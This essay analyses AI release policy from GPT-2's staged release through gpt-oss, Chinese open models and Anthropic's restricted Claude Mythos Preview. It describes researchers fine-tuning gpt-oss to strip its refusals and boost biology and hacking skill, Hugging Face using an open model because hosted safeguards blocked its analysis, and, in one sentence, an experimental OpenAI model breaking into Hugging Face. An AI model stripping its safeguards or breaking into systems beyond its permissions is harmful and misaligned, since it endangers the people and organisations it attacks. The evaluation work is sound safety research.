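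OpenAI monitored public forums for real abuse, including some forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues report that some people discussed misuse and a few made explicit plans, but none shared clearly malicious code. The people involved showed little technical understanding. OpenAI believed media attention to its announcement had prompted the discussions, which had declined by mid-May.

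This is reasonable evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about state-backed groups. OpenAI considered those groups the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2 but could not observe them, though it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

### The students' copy

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, had intended to publish one but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

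Later in August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how the pair did it with no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted Grover's public code and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests. Training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. Anyone could therefore download a full-size model before OpenAI released its own in November.

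The students argued that delay protects people only if a model is hard to copy, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. OpenAI accepted much of the first point, writing in its November report that "security through obscurity" was no longer valid because motivated people could replicate the results. It replied to the second that publishing a model also makes misuse possible and that no defence is perfect.

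OpenAI had called its original dataset and the code behind it too risky to release. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), the students' version, OpenWebText, contributed to the development of RoBERTa, on which OpenAI built its best detector. People downloaded OpenWebText about 1.2 million times in February 2023.

A company that delays a model controls only its own release, so the delay lasts only until another capable group publishes. If each of five groups independently had an 80% chance of holding back, all five would do so only about a third of the time. Leahy's decision shows that persuasion can work, but it has to work on every group capable of publishing a similar model.

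Delay also hinders some attackers much more than others. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, concludes that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done what the students did. OpenAI likewise expected staged release to affect mainly attackers of low or moderate skill. This matches Commey's later model, in which withholding delays opportunists far longer than sophisticated adversaries.

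Two students can't reproduce a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so withholding weights today would probably delay copying for longer than it did in 2019, unless a rival company or a state could build an equivalent. OpenAI also made copying easier in 2019 by publishing a paper on its methods. A company that wants a longer delay has a reason to withhold its methods as well as its weights, as OpenAI later did.

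### GPT-3 and the reasons for hosted access

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering it to selected customers through an API.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access through an API instead of publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research, safety work and policy work. Small companies could use an API, whereas the models were so expensive and difficult to run that few besides large companies could have used published weights. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access.

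The need for revenue is a business reason, even if OpenAI spent some of the money on safety. The cost of hardware is a reason to offer a hosted service, but not to withhold the weights. OpenAI could have offered the service and released the weights, and other companies could then have hosted GPT-3 for small firms, as they later did with Llama.

Of the reasons for keeping the weights private, only the ability to respond to misuse concerns safety. To support it, OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before launch, asking who would use it and how freely they could generate text. It also promised to cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

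Withholding the weights served both safety and revenue, because a customer who holds the weights can avoid both the provider's rules and its bill. Judging how much each purpose counted requires looking at cases where the two would require different decisions.

By 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, an open model about the same size as GPT-3, so publishing GPT-3's weights would probably have added little risk. In March 2024 OpenAI named two specialised models, CLIP and Whisper, as examples of weights it had released, but it still described its flagship models as available through APIs and products. At least for the oldest flagship models, commercial value explains keeping the weights private better than the risk of misuse does, though OpenAI may also have seen little demand for outdated weights.

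OpenAI also relaxed its rules on use. In 2020 it considered applications especially open to misuse if they let people easily generate large amounts of text from any prompt. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which let the public do much the same. Two years of supervised use may have reassured OpenAI, or the commercial opportunity may have grown.

OpenAI has used its power to cut off users. OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI could not have cut them off if the groups had held the weights. This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in defending hosted access, and it doesn't show how much harm the action prevented, since the hackers could turn to other models.

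### Microsoft's exclusive licence

In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, its main investor. Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model, while OpenAI (2020) did not use the word "exclusive" and emphasised that existing and future customers could keep using the API as usual.

GeekWire explained that Microsoft's exclusive license would give it sole access to GPT-3's code and underlying advances, though other companies could still query the model. Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3* quoted a post in which Elon Musk wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

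Microsoft presented the same deal as a way to democratise AI, saying it wanted to give researchers, entrepreneurs and hobbyists access to its AI platform. In Seger and colleagues' terms, Microsoft meant spreading the use of AI, while the licence kept the ability to develop the technology with two companies. Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* describes two products that came from the licence, one that translated plain English into formulas for people who could not program and a cloud service that sold businesses access to GPT-3.

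The exclusivity of Microsoft's GPT-3 license was commercial, because it protected the value of Microsoft's investment. Concern about misuse does not explain it, since OpenAI could have licensed GPT-3 to several companies on the same security terms, and each could have cut off abusive customers. That concern is consistent with sharing the technology with Microsoft, a large, identifiable company that could protect it and answer for its use.

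### GPT-4 and secrecy about methods

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. Like GPT-3, it was available only as a hosted model, but this time OpenAI also withheld the information others would need to build something similar. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It does not disclose the model's size, the hardware or computing power used, or further details of the dataset and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

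OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2 while it was still withholding the earlier model. It had disclosed GPT-2's size and explained how it chose the web pages for the training data, and it later listed the 1,000 websites that contributed most. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the company Nomic AI, complained that the 98-page GPT-4 paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training data. OpenAI promised to give further details to some outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

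Keeping GPT-4's methods secret, like withholding GPT-3's weights, slows both competitors and malicious copiers. This time, however, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition, because "it is simply a competitive environment" and the company did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, once models could cause serious harm.

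A Stanford University transcript published by STVP (2024) contains a similar answer, apparently also from Sutskever. Asked whether safety or the need for money had led the company to close its models, the speaker replied that the models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the main reason. These statements are credible because a company that wanted to look responsible would have given safety as the main reason.

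Sutskever also rejected OpenAI's earlier openness. timboucher.ca's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article about someone from OpenAI* quotes his reply when The Verge, a technology news site, asked why the company had changed its approach: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

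His argument concerned a future AGI, so it does not by itself justify secrecy about GPT-4. It also went further than his 2016 email to Musk, which had defended sharing as the right strategy for the short term. In January 2025, less than two years after that prediction, Altman took nearly the opposite position. After the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead, he said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI returned to open weights for some models later that year, partly because of competition, which had also contributed to its earlier decision to close its models.

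### From staged release to iterative deployment

OpenAI gave its fullest account of how these decisions fit together in March 2024, in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which was studying open-weight models. OpenAI wrote that both open weights and hosted products could be beneficial. It defended iterative deployment by arguing that developers have to learn from actual use because they can't predict in a laboratory all the ways people will use or abuse a system.

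Altman traces iterative deployment to GPT-2, but the strategy owes just as much to GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that it could learn from each one, but it published the weights each time and could not take them back. It released GPT-3 through an API instead, which let it withdraw access later. Iterative deployment combines gradual release with the ability to reverse a step, and it applies to a series of new models rather than to different sizes of one.

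The comment also said that OpenAI would not deploy a model rated "High" or "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing catastrophic risks, unless safeguards reduced the risk to "Medium". For open weights, it recommended testing what a malicious user could achieve by fine-tuning the model. If tests showed severe risks, the developer might limit access through its API, warn the operators of critical infrastructure, and give them the model early so they could strengthen their defences. OpenAI compared this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until its maker can fix it.

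OpenAI described early access for defenders two years before it and Anthropic restricted their cyber models in April 2026, so it did not invent the idea to justify those restrictions. But the comment suited OpenAI's commercial interests, because it defended hosted products and praised the US government's voluntary approach to testing.

### False alarm or rehearsal

Altman offered two readings of the GPT-2 episode when he called the worry about the model misplaced and also credited it with leading to iterative deployment. The episode may have been a false alarm, a low-stakes rehearsal for more dangerous models, or both. The public has a reason to discount later warnings if OpenAI misjudged the danger, but also a reason to tolerate some unnecessary ones if the rehearsal was useful.

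The evidence so far favours the view that the danger from GPT-2 was small. OpenAI stated in 2024 that it had not observed significant misuse during the staged release, and Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, written in April 2026, also judged the concern overblown. But some misuse may have gone unnoticed, because machine-written spam and reviews are hard to recognise. Researchers had shown in 2019 that even the smallest version could write convincing fake reviews after fine-tuning. The state-backed hackers' use of GPT-4 also suggests that the warning could be right about later models even if it was wrong about GPT-2.

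Websites could test OpenAI's worry directly by running modern detectors on archived posts and estimating how much machine-written text appeared before and after the full-size releases of August and November 2019. A clear rise among spam or propaganda accounts would suggest that OpenAI had been right to worry. Finding no rise would strengthen the case that it was a false alarm, although detectors would need very low error rates to measure a small change.

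The delay in releasing GPT-2 had limited drawbacks in some respects, since it lasted only nine months and researchers had the smaller versions throughout and a full-size copy for the last part. It also produced resources that others could use, including a template agreement for sharing models and a public detector. The Middlebury Institute later studied GPT-3 through the API. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who wrote the February 2019 announcement, later helped to found Anthropic, so experience of the episode reached both companies that restricted models in 2026. OpenAI had called the delay an experiment from the first day, so Altman was repeating its original description when he later called it one.

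It is less clear whether the experiment influenced OpenAI's decisions. In August 2019, OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post that said the credibility studies had made it "generally more cautious". By November, its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2, and OpenAI considered its own detector too inaccurate to use alone, but it still published the full model. OpenAI had said that bad findings or misuse might change its plan, and perhaps worse results would have changed it. The interpretation of the staged release as a rehearsal would be more convincing if internal records showed what result would have stopped it.

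Records from 2020 could also show whether OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 shaped its API. Altman is right to credit the practice to that episode if OpenAI's staff designed the API's access rules around what they had learned about misuse. If they had already chosen a paid API for revenue and added the misuse argument afterwards, OpenAI would probably have ended up with hosted access even if it had published GPT-2 in full on the first day.

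## Open weights at Meta and OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, Meta and OpenAI changed their policies on open weights in opposite directions. Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open weights. On 30 July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Six days later OpenAI, which had withheld the weights of its main language models since GPT-3, published the weights of two new models. Both companies now had much the same policy of publishing the weights of weaker models and withholding those of their best.

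### Why Meta published Llama

In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, under a licence that barred commercial use. Within about a week someone had leaked the weights on a public forum. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to businesses as well as researchers, and a year later it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version competed with the best closed models. Zuckerberg said that people had downloaded Llama a billion times by March 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* (2025).

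Zuckerberg published his reasons alongside Llama 3.1 in a letter called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. Meta's apps had long depended on Apple's phones and rules, and he did not want its AI to depend on a rival's closed model. He also argued that open models would give more people the benefits of AI and stop a few companies from holding all the power. Sceptics quoted in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field by giving away a powerful model.

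Meta could have had all of these motives. It earned its money from advertising, so giving Llama away cost it little. The free model also put pressure on the prices of companies that sold access to their models. The public gained from it whatever the motive, but such a commercial motive lasts only as long as the company has nothing to lose by sharing.

OODA Loop's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) reports that Llama's licence also restricted commercial use in products with more than 700 million users, which affected Meta's largest rivals and almost nobody else. Meta did not disclose the training data. For both reasons, Llama did not meet the definition of open-source AI adopted in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, the body that sets the standard for open-source software. Meta replied that there was no single definition.

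A licence restrains only people the developer can take to court. In late 2024, The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* described reports that China's army had begun using a version of Llama. Meta answered that this broke its terms, but it had no way to enforce them against a foreign army.

### Meta keeps its best model

Meta published two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it then delayed. The launch went badly. *Life After Llama* recounts critics' allegations that the training data contained answers to the tests on which Meta had reported its scores. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. In his July letter, Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits of "superintelligence" as broadly as possible, but warned that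 it would raise "novel safety concerns".

The reorganised laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but did not release the weights. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta also began selling access. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta priced version 1.1 below most comparable models and could subsidise the difference from advertising.

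Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell it. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called this licence an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Meta's documentation, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. It gives the same rating for hacking and loss of control, but marks those two ratings as inferred.

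On the same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which makes the fullest case for broad distribution by the head of any large AI company. He argued that no single AI could serve everyone's conflicting values, so safety had to come from a balance of power. If only one person had a superhuman lawyer, he wrote, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would become fairer. One person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that skill, people would repair their software. He said "the most dangerous scenario" was for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

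The comparison with lawyers works because the two sides in court face each other on equal terms. In computer security, an attacker needs one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to repair many systems, so equal tools don't guarantee an equal contest during the months before repairs are finished. Zuckerberg accepted part of this and proposed giving the government early versions of new models so that it could protect critical systems before release. On biology, he proposed tighter control of physical materials and a change of strategy if harmful cases appeared. A developer could change strategy for a hosted model, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

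The essay's critics disagreed with each other. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to pause advanced AI, asked why Meta thought anyone could control such systems. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about open models but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's.

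On 15 October Meta published Muse Spark Open, an open-weight version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters. Meta had given it extra safety training and said it met the company's release criteria, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). The August essay had promised that Meta's independent directors could approve such criteria and review each release against them, though Zuckerberg controls the company as its founder. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Wonder, a newer and stronger model. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

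### Safety or revenue at Meta

Meta's safety reason is hard to check because the July 2025 letter did not name any capability that would make a model too dangerous to publish, and Meta released no performance data for Muse Wonder.

In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. By 2026 it sold access, so free copies of its best model would have competed with its own service. The licence for Muse Spark Open requires any company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement with Meta before offering the model to customers through an API, as Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* explains. This stops a large cloud company from undercutting Meta, but it does nothing to stop a hacker, who would run the model privately.

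The six months between Muse Spark and its open version fit either explanation. In that time other developers published stronger open models, which reduced the harm Meta's release could add, and Meta moved on to newer versions, which reduced the revenue it could lose. A better test would be a model that earns Meta a lot of money but is no more dangerous than models already public, because safety could not explain a decision to withhold its weights.

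The record supports the commercial explanation more than the safety one. Meta published Llama when openness suited its business, and closed its best model once it had begun to build a business that openness would hurt. The safety concern may still be real, since a company can discover a risk at a time when acting on it also helps its business.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI also followed the market in returning to open weights. When it announced the plan in spring 2025, open models from Meta, the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek were gaining users. OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, under the same Apache licence that Meta later chose for Glimmer. The larger model could run on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas Llama 3.1 405B had needed at least eight. At the launch, OpenAI said open models would help smaller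 organisations and poorer countries that could not afford proprietary ones, and Altman wanted the world to build on an American open model.

Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had to consider how others might modify it. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, but refusal rates are a poor measure of risk when an attacker can retrain the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers modeled a skilled group of attackers with a computing budget in the millions of dollars but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, and then to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

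The researchers easily removed the model's refusals. The altered version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. In separate tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It scored below o3 on every hacking test. Without hints, no model completed the most realistic hacking exercises, which took place on simulated networks. Further training in hacking helped little, because the model's failures came mostly from general weaknesses such as managing its time badly and stopping too soon.

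The relevant threshold was "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so a model no stronger than o3 should have been below it too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

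OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology. OpenAI could offer it because the company controlled the product's safeguards, which it could not do for weights that users had downloaded.

Wallace and colleagues list most of the study's weaknesses themselves. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and most of the tests measured harmless skills that stand in for dangerous ones. Attackers with better data or tools might get further, and tools will improve while the weights stay the same. The researchers also did not give the Chinese models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those models and made gpt-oss look worse by comparison than it should.

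### How marginal risk works in practice

OpenAI applied an absolute test, whether gpt-oss could reach High, and a marginal one, whether its release would significantly advance the biological capability available from open models. On most of the evaluations, some existing open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new capability.

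On a hypothetical scale of dangerous capability, High begins at 100 and the best open model scores 80. Publishing a model that scores 75 gives attackers nothing new. Publishing one that scores 82 gives them two more points of capability, and publishing a frontier model that scores 105 gives them 25 more and crosses the High threshold. That last release adds risk even if a hosted model already scores 105, because the hosted model's provider can refuse requests and cut off users.

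Under this reasoning, once frontier models have crossed the threshold, developers can release open weights only for models behind the frontier. Until then, they can release the weights of frontier models too. In August 2025 OpenAI judged that no existing model was close to High in hacking, so if hacking were the only risk, it could have published the weights of even its best model.

A marginal test used alone has the same flaw as OpenAI's step-by-step comparisons of GPT-2. If each developer may add two points, ten releases can take open models from 80 to 100 without any single release looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend measuring absolute risk as well. They also expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

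Under the marginal test, one company's release decisions also depend on what other companies have released. All three open models in the comparison came from China. As Chinese developers publish more, an American company can publish more while adding little risk.

### Brooks's objection

Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, attacked this arrangement in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), published in AI Frontiers almost four weeks after gpt-oss appeared. He saw Meta and OpenAI settling on a policy of opening only models behind the frontier and keeping their most capable ones closed, and warned of "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents the most capable AI from a few companies. Customers of a hosted model can't examine it for hidden faults or freely adapt it to their own field, and they must trust the provider to keep their data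 private.

Brooks argued that a restriction needs strong evidence. He said a regulator should consider how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how confident anyone can be in those estimates. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, whose experts disagreed widely about losing control of AI and could not say whether AI would favour attackers or defenders in computer security. Safeguards inside a model are also only one of many defences. Software companies can repair flaws, banks can block payments, and suppliers can control the materials for biological weapons. He would let developers publish by default. If necessary, governments could require an outside evaluation before release, a report to government institutes and a written justification.

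OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss, although it judged the results itself. If the evaluation is inconclusive, Brooks would publish, while a cautious developer would wait.

The best reply to Brooks starts from his concession that a developer may be unable to withdraw open weights if a danger appears after release. Waiting delays the benefits by some months, but a mistaken release is permanent. Some of the evidence he wants can come only from real use, and a hosted release can supply it while the developer can still act. Suppose that one frontier model in 20 has a severe capability that every earlier test missed but that six months of hosted use reveals. Waiting six months before publishing the weights would catch that model but delay the other 19. The wait is worthwhile if the one bad release would do more harm than the 19 delays.

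Events have since strengthened one of Brooks's premises and weakened another, that even the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Hackers evidently find open models useful, though the report doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without one.

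Open weights helped the victim of an attack in July 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because safeguards on hosted models had blocked the work.

The reply to Brooks therefore justifies delaying a release, but not a permanent gap. A developer relying on this reply would name the danger it was looking for and set a date to review its decision. Without those steps, a temporary precaution looks the same as the arrangement Brooks feared.

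### How far behind the open models are

The gap varies by task, and release dates measure it only roughly. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. Two months later DeepSeek reported that its own reasoning model had solved 52.5% of a set of advanced mathematics problems, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's preview. It published the weights of the finished model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's preview. OpenAI published gpt-oss a little under four months after o3, and gpt-oss still performed slightly worse. Meta took six months to publish a version of Muse Spark. These are well-known successes, so the typical lag may be longer.

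The gap has been larger in hacking. In July 2026 The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* noted that even Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot, trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests. By November Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, was citing reports that Chinese models were closing this gap.

A lag of months limits what a restriction can achieve. If open models match a withheld capability after six months, the restriction gives defenders at most six months to prepare. As in Commey's model, that delay helps only defenders who finish their repairs before it ends.

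The same lag is how far behind the public is when it has to rely on open weights. With most frontier models, this matters only to people who need to run a model themselves, since everyone else can pay for hosted access. When a company restricts the hosted model too, the best open model may be all that excluded users have. Even if the lag in months stays constant, the gap in ability can grow. If the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete doubled every four months, models six months behind would manage tasks only about 35% as long. They would manage tasks of just under three hours when the frontier reached eight hours, and about 28 hours when it reached 80.

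Zuckerberg has himself said how much a few months are worth. In his August essay he called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable".

### The part played by Chinese developers

Chinese companies supply most of the strong open models, and in mid-2026 Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* judged that they provided practically all of the up-to-date ones. American businesses as well as hobbyists use these models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, summarises a November 2026 congressional report on this. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users, but its records also omit anyone who runs a model on their own machines.

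Much of this is due to price, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that open-weight models gave it "full flexibility", and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on one of Moonshot's. Governments have done the same. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Japan's largest model, the partly state-funded Rakuten AI 3.0, is based on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is based on Qwen.

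This is broad distribution, and most of it came from companies that had never promised it to humanity. People can keep the weights they have downloaded, but they now depend on a handful of Chinese companies, and on the Chinese government, for the next version.

### New limits in China and the United States

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export controls. The draft would require licences to export the core technology of the largest models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds that include training with 10^26 computing operations, a size of two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten. Accounts differ on whether these thresholds apply to every such model. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026)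 reports that they apply to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

The draft treats hosted access and weights differently. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports would get a simpler procedure, such as automatic licensing. The ministries took comments until 15 November, but one part applied at once. It requires companies to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies or license them abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as showing that Beijing can shut off the supply, not that it has decided to.

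Some companies have already become more cautious. Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba announced its latest Qwen flagship without releasing the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would soon be capable enough to do real harm. But Alibaba had also kept its best model closed months before the draft, apparently for business reasons, so its motives are open to the same doubt as Meta's.

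It is also uncertain how well a developer can remove a skill from an open model. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that was trained on all of that material.

American officials have focused on the use of Chinese models. In July 2026, the White House preferred bans on particular models to a general ban, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report. OpenAI signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, while the Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on the Chinese ones, which compete with both companies on price. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer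 on its trade blacklist over copying from American models. In November, officials were considering a milder rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

Limits on either side would change the lag. If Beijing kept the next strong models from being released abroad, a capability that an American company withheld would take longer to become public. Defenders would have more time, users without access would fall further behind, and American developers applying a marginal test could publish less. The congressional report recommends that the United States build up its own open models. The supply would then depend on companies such as Meta and OpenAI that publish only models they have already surpassed.

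## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Meta and OpenAI kept the weights of their best models private but generally let the public use them as hosted services. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described it as a general-purpose model that had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that attackers with such a model would exploit flaws faster than anyone could repair them. It therefore gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme also called Project Glasswing, so that they could make repairs first.

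Anthropic named twelve launch partners: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

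Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, attributes the decision "largely" to these hacking skills. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that the risk of someone creating new chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even if it had released the model to everyone. A footnote adds that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic therefore restricted the model more than its rules required, and those rules did not determine who should get access or when the restriction should end.

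The restriction did not withdraw a product promised to customers. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to make this version of the model generally available. Anthropic's staff had used an early version since 24 February, and some partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement.

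*Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the launch a departure from how companies had released such models. GPT-3 had also started with selected customers, but they could build almost any acceptable product with it, while Anthropic limited both who could use its model and for what purpose.

### How good the model was at hacking

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a program do something it should not. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better at both. It said the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most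 of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published its own test results within a week. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model had solved any of these before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

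These networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit writing. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. It is less certain that the model was a large advance in finding flaws. A startup called AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview on their code, it found one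 minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the AI tools they already used.

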